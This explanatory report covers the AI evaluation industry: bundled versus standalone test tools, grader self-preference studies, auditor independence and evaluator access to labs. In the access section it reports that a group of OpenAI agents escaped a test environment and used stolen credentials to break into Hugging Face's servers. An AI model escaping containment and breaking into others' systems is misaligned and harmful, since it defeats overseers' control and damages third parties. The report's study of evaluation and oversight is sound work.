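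Sacra considers trust a bigger risk than compatibility. It argues that companies using models from several providers have a reason to prefer a tester that none of those providers owns, even if Promptfoo works equally well with all their models. Developers were still using the tool after the purchase. Socket's *promptfoo* shows about 228,000 downloads a week for a version from this period, though automated systems often download the same program many times. But Sacra expects hesitation from the people who approve large contracts, and they are often not the developers who download a free program.

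### Is OpenAI still a threat to standalone vendors?

Sacra's note on bundling uses Evals as one of its two main examples of a provider's tool that takes customers from standalone vendors. The note was still online in August 2026, two months after OpenAI announced that Evals would close. The tool had three months left by then, so anyone relying on the note would have overestimated the threat from Evals.

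The threat to independent vendors remains and may have grown. Sacra expected customers who use a single provider to choose that provider's tools, and those who use several to stay with independent vendors. Evals fitted this forecast fairly well, since it could not test tool use by rivals' models. Promptfoo does not, because it is free, belongs to OpenAI and tests agents built on almost any model. Vendors that were counting on customers with several providers now have to compete with OpenAI for them.

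## When does a free bundled tool drive out a paid one?

A free tool can take customers from a better paid one if the difference in quality isn't worth the price and the trouble of taking on another supplier. A company that needs only one of the two should buy the standalone tool only if

v_s − p − c > v_n

Here v_s is what the standalone tool is worth to the company in a year, p is its price, c is the cost of approving another vendor, and v_n is what the provider's native tool is worth. The standalone vendor therefore has to charge less than v_s − c − v_n. The formula leaves out the cost of test tokens because the company pays for them with either tool.

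Suppose the standalone tool is worth $100,000 a year to a company and approving the vendor costs $15,000. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Buyer's situation | Value of native tool (v_n) | Highest price for the standalone tool |
|---|---|---|
| No free rival exists | $0 | $85,000 |
| Uses one provider's models | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Uses several providers' models | $20,000 | $65,000 |

The native tool in the second row is much worse than the paid one, yet it cuts the highest price by $60,000. If serving such a customer costs $30,000 a year, the vendor can no longer make a profit on the sale. The company in the third row will pay more because a native tool that properly tests only one provider's models is of limited use to it. But if Promptfoo, which is free and has no such limit, were worth $60,000 to this company, the highest price would fall back to $25,000.

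The refund shop faces the same choice with smaller sums. Braintrust's $249 plan costs $2,988 a year. Suppose the plan is worth $5,000 to the shop, and checking the vendor's terms takes $500 of staff time. With no free rival, the shop would pay up to $4,500, so it would buy the plan. If a free tool is worth $2,000 to the shop, the most it would pay for the plan drops to $2,500, which is below the price, and Braintrust loses the sale.

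### The cost of approving another vendor

Before a bank's developers can send loan files to a new vendor, its lawyers have to agree a contract and its security staff have to review how the vendor stores data. Sacra's *Procurement Barriers Favor In-Provider Evals* argues that this approval process is the main threat to independent vendors. A bank, hospital or government department can run a model provider's native tool under a contract, cloud account and security review it already has. The native tool may be worse, but the buyer doesn't have to approve another company's access to confidential files.

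If its review cost $45,000 instead of $15,000, the bank in the second row would turn down the standalone tool even at a price of zero, because the tool's $40,000 advantage over its free rival would not cover the cost of approving it. But most of this cost comes in the first year. Spread over a three-year contract, the $45,000 becomes $15,000 a year, and the bank would again pay up to $25,000. It would have to believe that the vendor will still exist in three years, and the recent sales and closures give it reason to doubt that.

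Vendors can make it easier for customers to approve their tools. Langfuse lets customers run its software on their own machines, so their data stays with them. Vals AI lets customers run their own models and upload only the answers for grading, according to Sacra. But an answer about a loan may be as confidential as the loan file. A vendor can also sell itself to a company that large customers have already approved. A bank that buys from Cisco may find it easier to add Galileo now than when Galileo was an independent start-up.

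Sacra gives no figures on how many buyers have chosen a native tool for this reason. The argument is plausible, but it applies mainly to vendors that need to hold sensitive data. Vals AI is especially vulnerable, because its most valuable tests use legal, financial and medical documents.

### Why a provider would charge nothing

A model provider can earn money from a free test tool in ways that a standalone vendor can't. The refund shop's provider would earn just as much from test tokens if the shop ran the same tests in Braintrust, so the free tool adds to that revenue only if it leads the shop to test more.

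Getting the agent into use sooner is probably worth more to the provider. A shop that doubts its agent will keep it in a pilot. Once released, the agent might handle 500 conversations a day, each using five cents of tokens, which would bring the provider $750 a month in revenue. If free tests persuade the shop to launch three months earlier, the provider takes in an extra $2,250.

A native tool can also discourage customers from leaving. If it tests competitors' models badly, the shop can't find out as easily as it could with an independent tool whether a competitor's cheaper model would handle refunds just as well. And if the shop stores its cases, graders and past results in the native tool, it has to move them all before it can switch. The wish to keep customers explains Promptfoo less well, because Promptfoo has neither drawback.

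### The theory of bundling

Economists have studied tying, a stricter version of this practice in which a company sells one product only to customers who also take another, or gives those customers a better price. Free test tools are a mild form of tying. The shop doesn't have to use its provider's tool, but it pays the same price for tokens either way.

US courts long treated tying as a way for a monopolist in one market to take over a second. Economists associated with the University of Chicago objected that the monopolist would gain nothing. One of them, Richard Posner, gave an example with punch cards. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that needs one second of computer time and ten cards, which cost a cent each on the open market. The only computer maker can charge 90 cents for the second and let the customer buy the cards elsewhere. If it instead makes the customer buy the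 cards from it at ten cents each, the cards alone cost the customer $1, so it has to give the computer time away. After paying ten cents for the cards itself, it still makes 90 cents.

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, showed that this objection assumes a second market with many competitors whose costs stay in proportion to their sales, so that none can be driven out. Many real companies have large fixed costs and need a certain volume of sales to cover them. In Whinston's model, a monopolist that commits itself to selling only a bundle loses the profit on its monopoly product whenever a customer refuses the bundle. It therefore competes hard for every customer, and its rival in the second market may lose so many sales that it closes.

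Evaluation software has fixed costs, mostly engineers' salaries. A hypothetical vendor with fixed costs of $8 million and 400 customers that each pay $25,000 a year takes in $10 million and makes a profit. If 120 customers switch to a free tool, its revenue falls to $7 million and it has to shrink, sell itself or close. If it closes, the other 280 customers lose a tool they were willing to pay for.

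Whinston also found conditions under which tying fails. In his simplest case, the monopolist gains nothing from a bundle it can drop at any time, so it has to commit to the bundle, for instance by designing the two products as one. Tying may also fail to exclude a rival if many of the rival's customers have little interest in the monopolist's main product. Posner's objection still holds when customers must use the two products together and the monopolist's product is essential for every use of the other. If OpenAI were the only company that made AI models, it would have little reason to drive out Braintrust, because better testing would help it sell more tokens.

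OpenAI has strong competitors, however, which gives it a motive to bundle a free testing tool that a secure monopolist would lack. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) shows how a company can use tying to protect its main product from future competition, especially in industries where technology changes fast. An independent test tool that makes models easy to compare could lead customers to switch away from a leading provider. The provider might then want to replace the tool even if it earned nothing from testing.

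In *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, Nalebuff (2004) found that when a company has market power in two products, bundling them makes it harder for a rival with only one to enter. Suppose a cloud company sells data storage and test software at $50 each. A customer values the storage at $70 and the tests at $60, but would value a specialist's tests at $80. If the cloud company sells its products separately, the specialist can charge up to $70. If it sells them only as a pair, for the same total of $100, the customer has to give up the storage to avoid paying for the cloud company's tests, so the specialist can charge no more than $50.

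A company can profit from bundling even if its rival stays in business. De Cornière shows this for products that competing businesses buy under secret contracts. Large companies often buy AI models on privately negotiated terms, so this result may fit the AI market better than economic models of consumer goods do.

### Netscape, Slack and Datadog

Netscape is the standard example of a company that lost to a bundle. Its web browser ran on Microsoft's Windows, and Microsoft included its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows at no extra charge. Both browsers opened the same pages, so in the buyer's formula v_n was close to v_s for most people, and Netscape could charge very little. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, list Netscape among the companies that Microsoft's rival products "extinguished".

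Microsoft also had a defensive motive. The US Justice Department argued that Netscape's browser could have become a base for programs that ran on any operating system, which would have made Windows less important. Waldman said in a presentation that his work with Carlton in some sense formalizes this argument. A test tool that lets customers switch models easily could pose a similar but smaller threat to a model provider, since customers can already switch without it.

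Slack, a workplace messaging service, did better. Microsoft included a competing product, Teams, by default in its office software for businesses. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* (2025), the Commission opened an investigation in July 2023 after a complaint from Slack. A year later, it reached the preliminary view that Microsoft dominated the market for online office software and had been tying Teams to it since at least April 2019.

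In September 2025 Microsoft accepted binding commitments to sell versions of its office software without Teams at a lower price, make competing products work properly with its own, and let customers take their Teams messages elsewhere. It also agreed to widen the price difference between some versions with and without Teams by 50%. Slack and a second complainant, the German video-meeting company Alfaview, had already withdrawn their complaints (Euronews, 2025).

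Slack survived the bundle, but as part of the software company Salesforce, much as Langfuse and Galileo survive inside larger firms.

Datadog remained independent and grew large. Its software shows companies how their applications and servers are running, often on clouds owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Datadog's 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K*, lists all three companies' monitoring tools as competitors. Yet Datadog had about 32,700 customers at the end of that year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.20 billion, up 35% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Datadog Q3 2026* (2026). About 4,860 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year.

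Datadog works across any mix of clouds and a company's own machines, and it connects to more than 1,000 other products. A company that uses both Amazon's cloud and Google's can see everything in one place, which makes each cloud's own tool less useful. Datadog also sells some two dozen products that share the same data, so a customer that has already approved Datadog can add another product with little extra work.

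Datadog's success is somewhat encouraging for standalone evaluation vendors, but few of them resemble Datadog. Since 2024 it has sold a product that traces AI applications and checks their quality. Datadog is itself a bundler for the thousands of companies that already use its other software, so a small evaluation vendor has to compete with it as well as with the model providers. Its success is also weak evidence of how often monitoring companies survive competition from the clouds' own tools, because those that lost are harder to notice.

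### When platform owners compete with their suppliers

Studies of many companies give a better idea of the odds. Zhu and Liu studied Amazon, which sells goods itself and also hosts outside sellers. In June 2013 they recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell 3% of them. It favoured products with strong sales and good reviews, and avoided those that needed more work from sellers, measured by how many customer questions they had to answer.

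Zhu and Liu compared each product that Amazon had started selling with a similar one that it had not. Demand was higher for the products that Amazon sold, and shipping was $1.84 cheaper on average. The original sellers were six percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them. Affected sellers also cut their whole range on Amazon by 24.1% relative to unaffected sellers.

A software company has more scope to change its product than a shop that resells toys. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android developers who faced a growing threat that Google would enter their markets. The developers innovated less on the threatened apps, raised the prices of those apps, and put more effort into new and unthreatened ones. Since many of the threatened apps had similar features, Wen and Zhu suggest that some of the lost work would have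 been wasteful.

Evaluation vendors seem to be making similar moves. According to Sacra, Galileo turned its tests into controls that can block an agent's harmful actions as they happen, and Patronus sells ready-made graders for problems such as invented facts. Both moved away from simply running test cases, which the native tools do well enough for many customers.

A platform owner's entry into a market can also encourage innovation. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* examines 6,620 Android apps around the time Google launched its photo app in 2015. Affected apps became 9.6% more likely to release major updates than similar apps outside Google's new market.

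*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) helps explain why the results differ. The title is developers' slang for Apple copying an outside app. Leyden studied 23 cases from 2016 to 2021, using similar apps in Google's store as a comparison group because Apple's new products did not compete there. On average, 23% fewer new competitors entered a market after Apple did. But many markets showed no significant effect on most of the outcomes he measured, and the apps most similar to Apple's product were harmed much more than less similar ones.

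The effect also depended on how Apple entered the market. When Apple built a feature into the iPhone's operating system, competing apps raised their prices by 65 cents on average, and the share of free apps fell by 10.3 percentage points. When Apple released a separate app that users had to choose, prices rose by four cents and the share of free apps barely changed. If evaluation follows this pattern, tests built into Google's or Amazon's agent platform will affect independent vendors more than a separate program such as Promptfoo. OpenAI's plan to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier would then matter more than the free download.

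Phone apps are cheap consumer products, so these numbers should not be used to forecast sales of business software. But they are some evidence that vendors whose products closely match a provider's free tool will suffer most.

### Which evaluation customers are exposed?

Developers who use one provider's models and mainly want to test before a release, like the refund shop, are the easiest customers for a vendor to lose. A bank that has put all its agents on one cloud may be just as easy to lose, despite its larger budget, because using the cloud's bundled tool avoids another security review.

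Companies that use several model providers used to be safer customers for independent vendors, but Promptfoo now competes for them. Vendors can still win their business by offering better monitoring of live agents, or if these companies don't want a test tool owned by a model provider. Model providers' own tools are less of a threat in live monitoring, where Sacra expects independent vendors to stay competitive. The threat there comes from Datadog, Cisco and other companies that already store customers' logs.

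Vendors that sell scarce human work are less exposed to free tools. A free program can't give a hospital tests that doctors wrote for its own records, or give an AI lab the votes of Arena's five million evaluators. Amazon tends to avoid products that take a lot of work, which suggests that model providers will be slow to offer such services. They could hire experts, though, if the market became large enough.

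A company that must convince an outsider is also a promising customer. If an insurer refuses to accept results from the provider's own tool, v_n falls to zero for that purpose and the highest price in the example returns to $85,000. Free tools therefore make it harder for an independent vendor to get most developers to use its software, but they do less to stop buyers from demanding its certificate. The vendor would need to earn enough from certificates to replace its lost software income.

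### Would competition law help?

Antitrust enforcement would probably not come soon enough to protect a paid tool. Microsoft had begun tying Teams to its other products by April 2019, and its binding commitments came nearly six and a half years after that date. OpenAI launched Evals and announced its closure in less than half that time.

A complaint would also be harder to win. The EU rule that the Commission applied to Microsoft covers only dominant companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell leading models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete in cloud services, so a regulator would first have to find a market that one of them dominates. It would then have to weigh the harm to vendors against the benefit of free testing to customers, and Whinston found that driving out a rival can be good or bad overall. Because his results vary, Leyden concludes that regulators should intervene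 case by case instead of banning platform owners from competing with their suppliers. Even the Teams case ended without a finding that Microsoft had broken the law, although the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover if it breaks its commitments.

The main remedy in that case, a cheaper version without the bundled product, would do little for evaluation vendors. Customers already pay only for tokens, so a regulator would have to make providers charge for testing or give a discount to customers who refuse it. The other two remedies would help more. A right to export test cases and graders in working form would have helped customers who had to leave Evals. A right for outside tools to read an agent's full traces would let independent vendors offer the same tests as the provider. The law could matter a great deal if a dominant provider cut off access to those traces.

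## Does it matter who does the grading?

An insurer that rejects results from a model provider's own test tool presumably suspects that the tool favours the provider's models. The grader could introduce this bias. A shop that builds its refund agent on GPT may also use GPT to judge how clearly the agent explained a refund, and GPT might give higher scores to its own style of writing. But independent vendors can have reasons to be lenient too, because some sell to the labs whose models they rank.

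### Do model graders favour their own models?

Several experiments have found that AI models, when asked to choose between two answers, tend to pick the one they wrote. That could be bias, but a strong model also writes better answers than a weak one and would be right to prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a model gives its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' real quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

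A model that can't solve a hard maths problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, and so pick its own wrong answer out of confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this confusion from bias. They took questions on which a model's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the model chose its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the model's answer with a third model's, which had also lost to the rival's, and asked the model to choose again. The model can't favour itself in this second comparison, so they measured self-preference as how much more often it chose its own losing answers than other models' losing answers.

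In the test on 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Some larger models still showed a substantial bias. When the largest version of Llama 3.3 got a multiple-choice question wrong, it still chose its own answer over the better one 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer. That figure is based on just 58 questions. GPT-4, by contrast, judged its own poor news summaries more harshly than those of other models.

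A company is unlikely to have a model grade itself, but it might well use one GPT model to grade an agent built on another. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders favor answers from their own model family, using two sizes of model from each of four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A grader from each family compared answers to 194 prompts for all six pairings of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model graded its own answers.

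Awuni and colleagues measured whether graders favor their own model family by keeping the answers the same and changing the grader. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families showed a bias, between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Comparing the Qwen grader's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers gives a gap of 16 points, but much of that is there because Qwen's answers were good. The same comparison missed Yi's bias, which was as large as Qwen's, because Yi's answers were weak.

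The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for which answers human experts preferred. It may come from familiarity, since graders could predict text from their own model family much more easily. Adjusting for this difference in predictability reduced the effect by 61%.

Not every study finds a bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten graders, including the recent Kimi K2.6, and found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality. But the graders differed widely, so an average near zero is weak evidence of how the particular grader a company uses will behave.

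The evidence suggests a modest bias that depends on the grader and the task. If a neutral grader would split 100 comparisons evenly between two agents, a 7-point bias would make it 57–43. That could decide a close choice between GPT and Claude. The bias matters less for the shop's release rule, which compares two versions of the same agent, because a constant bias raises both scores. It doesn't affect the code graders that check whether the agent paid out too much.

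A worse problem with model graders is that their choice can depend on the order of the answers. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the grader picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

### Can the customer simply choose another grader?

A provider can reply that its tool isn't necessarily biased, because the customer writes the test cases, sets the pass mark and can choose another grader. In Promptfoo, for example, a customer that distrusts a GPT grader can have Claude grade the same conversations.

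A careful company can protect itself by using graders from four model families, showing each one the answers in both orders, and checking a sample against its own staff's opinions. This would take eight judgments per comparison instead of one. At the six cents per judgment that Atlan paid in its trial, 200 comparisons would cost $96 instead of $12. The choice of graders can affect the results. In the four-family experiment, changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

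A busier shop may keep the tool's default grader, which the provider chooses in a native tool. The provider also decides which ready-made metrics and attacks to include. If a red-teaming tool has no test for a customer who splits a $400 refund request into four smaller ones, a shop that relies on the ready-made tests may never learn that its agent allows this.

Results are also less convincing to outsiders when a company can choose its own grader. A start-up that sells refund agents could try four graders and advertise the score from the most lenient one. An insurer would need to know that the start-up chose the grader before seeing any results, or that someone else chose it.

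Providers also grade their own models and publish the scores, and a customer can't repeat those tests with a different grader unless the provider releases them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised this self-grading in a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

### How independent are independent vendors?

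Standalone vendors don't sell the models they test, but some depend on the companies that do. Arena relies on them for income, and Vals AI relies on them for publicity. To have a score ready on launch day, a benchmark publisher also needs early access to the model, which the lab can refuse. Vendors such as Braintrust, which sell software to the companies that build agents, have less reason to please any one lab.

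Investors can also create a conflict. Some investment firms, such as Andreessen Horowitz, back evaluators. If such a firm also owns shares in a lab, a damaging test result could reduce the value of those shares. This pressure is probably weaker than the risk of losing a customer, since investors rarely see a test before publication.

Some evaluators may also hope that a lab will buy them, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly turned it down. In November, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors of its safety work.

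The best-documented complaint about an independent evaluator concerns Arena's public ranking, then called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few providers could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest score from several versions can inflate the result even if no version is better than the others. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would correct the error, but only if the ranking ignores the earlier ones.

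The large providers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the ranking and OpenAI 20.4%. A lab can use these data to train its next model to please Arena's voters. In the researchers' experiments, extra data of this kind improved results by up to 112% on a test made of similar questions, though a model's place in the public ranking would not necessarily improve as much. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes the study's finding that Arena also showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them.

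Arena's operators replied that every provider was welcome to submit more models, and that they had not treated one provider unfairly just because another chose to test more. This reply answers the complaint about access better than the one about withdrawn scores. A small lab that could have tested 27 versions but tested only one would still be at a disadvantage. Earlier that month, the operators had announced rule changes after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one it released.

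The larger change after the study appeared in April 2025 was commercial. By September, Arena was selling private evaluations, so a lab can now pay for the kind of private testing that Singh and colleagues criticised. That doesn't show that Arena raises its customers' scores, and Arena would have a lot to lose if people thought its ranking was for sale. But readers could better judge a lab's score if Arena published how many versions the lab had tested first.

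### When companies choose and pay their auditors

A certifier has a more direct conflict of interest if the company that wants the certificate chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. A start-up that fails with one auditor can try another, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. AIUC's position is even more complicated because it also wrote the standard.

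The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. About half of the 473 factories in the experiment continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

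For the other half, Duflo and colleagues changed three things at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements without telling the auditors which ones. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but in repeat measurements, 59% did.

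Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Harvard Business School's summary for managers understates this by describing audits under the old system as 80% more likely to be falsely favourable. An 80% fall means the old rate was five times the new one.

The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They presumably expected the regulator to act once it received honest reports. Since the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the money or the repeat checks.

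Duflo and colleagues mention credit ratings as another market with the same conflict. Rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid them, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

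Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, and both agencies kept good reputations for decades. Their worst failures came with mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. A few large banks created most of these securities and could take their business to another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices also contributed, so it's hard to say how much the conflict of interest was to blame. But the agencies' concern for their reputations did not keep their ratings accurate.

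Auditors of AI agents have the same incentive. Like the Gujarat auditors, they measure something against a limit, and a result that just passes pleases the client. If a certificate requires an agent to pass 95% of hostile cases, an insurer should be suspicious if most certified agents score 95% or 96%. An evaluator that depends on a few large labs is also in much the same position as a rating agency that depended on a few large banks.

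Repeat checks should be easier for agents than for factories. An engineer has to travel to a factory to measure its chimney emissions, which may have changed since the first visit. A second tester can run the same forty refund cases on a saved copy of the agent and pay only for the tokens. The tester needs enough runs to tell a dishonest report from random variation in the agent's results.

The rest of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. The law required the factories to have an audit, but a start-up can refuse an auditor that someone else picked. Random assignment also requires many auditors with similar skills, and few organisations can test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities. Testing refund agents takes less specialised knowledge, so random assignment might work better there. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them, whereas an honest report about a bad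 refund agent will make a difference only if insurers or customers act on it.

### Evaluators see only what developers show them

An honest evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer hides the evidence. A start-up might give its auditor a better-behaved version of its refund agent than the one the shops use. The problem is worse with the most advanced models, because much of the evidence about their risks is inside the company. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that outside auditors typically get only the public API and rarely see training data or code. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that an evaluator's level of access shapes its whole method.

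Companies began to offer evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI revealed this in July and brought in METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

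On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) later reported that he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face incident. In a joint letter, the three researchers wrote that Korbak had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

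OpenAI disputes this account. It described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to enforce confidentiality rules even when an employee shares secrets with an evaluator. But evaluators rely on employees to tell them what to look for, and the firings could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

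On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce as its outside assessors. The terms fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

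Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

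Apollo Research accepted a different restriction. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

Anthropic has been more generous. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

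Even so, readers had to take a lot on trust in METR's first report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could at least disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing.

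Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. But if the final report covers only the repaired system, an insurer won't learn how often the developer releases agents with such holes. The report should give the results from before and after the repair.

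### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Anthropic argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it for money or operations. METR meets the financial part of this test fairly well, since it is funded by donations, but it also accepts free access and tokens from AI companies. In August 2026, METR reported that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. That money can pay for thorough work on a few leading labs, but donors are less likely to pay for routine audits of thousands of AI agents that handle refunds.

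Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* calls for assessors "with no financial stake in the outcome". Forum AI sells evaluations, so it would gain if governments and companies took this advice. The standard is also hard for commercial vendors to meet, since a vendor that wants repeat business has some stake in its client's result.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, similar to Gujarat's central pool. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. An evaluator would depend less on any one lab, but if the companies controlled the fund together, they could still refuse to pay an evaluator they all disliked. The forum's report on outside assessments, part of its series on safety frameworks, recommends them only "where appropriate",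 which leaves a lot to the companies' judgment.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the auditing institute AVERI, wants common rules for auditors. Brundage and colleagues at 27 other institutions (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose eight principles for audits, including independence, access to information and continuous monitoring. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a more specific standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Such disclosure lets readers take a conflict of interest into account, though it doesn't remove the conflict. California's scheme, under which the state would designate independent verification organizations to assess AI systems, also addresses how those organizations are paid.

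These proposals mostly concern the largest labs, but a central pool could also work for companies that sell ordinary agents. If 200 start-ups each paid $20,000 for a certificate, the pool would have $4 million. If each audit cost $18,000, the pool could pay for all 200 and have $400,000 left. Repeat tests are cheaper because the test cases already exist. If they cost $10,000 each, the remaining money would cover rechecks of 40 agents, or one in five. An auditor whose results repeatedly failed these checks would get no more work.

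Insurers would be good candidates to run the pool, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. They would still need to agree among themselves to reject other certificates. Otherwise, a start-up worried about getting a strict auditor could buy a certificate from a company that let it choose its own auditor.

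## Can agent tests measure safety well enough to serve as a standard?

For a certificate to be useful, an agent that passes one firm's test should pass another's too, and agents that pass should do less damage in use than agents that fail. Current tests can find common failures and check whether an agent resists known attacks, but they can't rule out rare, serious failures. Two testers can also easily get different scores for the same agent.

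### What a clean result proves

Suppose the refund agent pays out wrongly with probability p in each conversation. Its chance of getting through n independent test conversations without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean result would take a lot of luck. The usual 95% limit rules out every value of p for which that luck had less than a 5% chance, so the highest failure rate left is the solution of

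(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the agent could still fail 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a shop with 500 conversations a day would make three wrong payments every two days. The last column below assumes ten cents of tokens per run.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million conversations | Cost of tokens |
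|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 | $5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | $100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $300,000 |

A bank could afford the tokens for 30,000 runs, but it would struggle to find 30,000 different conversations, and repeating the same ones doesn't help much. The shop runs ten hostile cases five times each. If the agent's success depends only on which trick the customer tries, the shop has ten independent trials, not fifty, and even if the agent passes every run, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which traces bounds of this kind back to 1934, lists shared causes like this among the reasons its own calculations for agents could be wrong.

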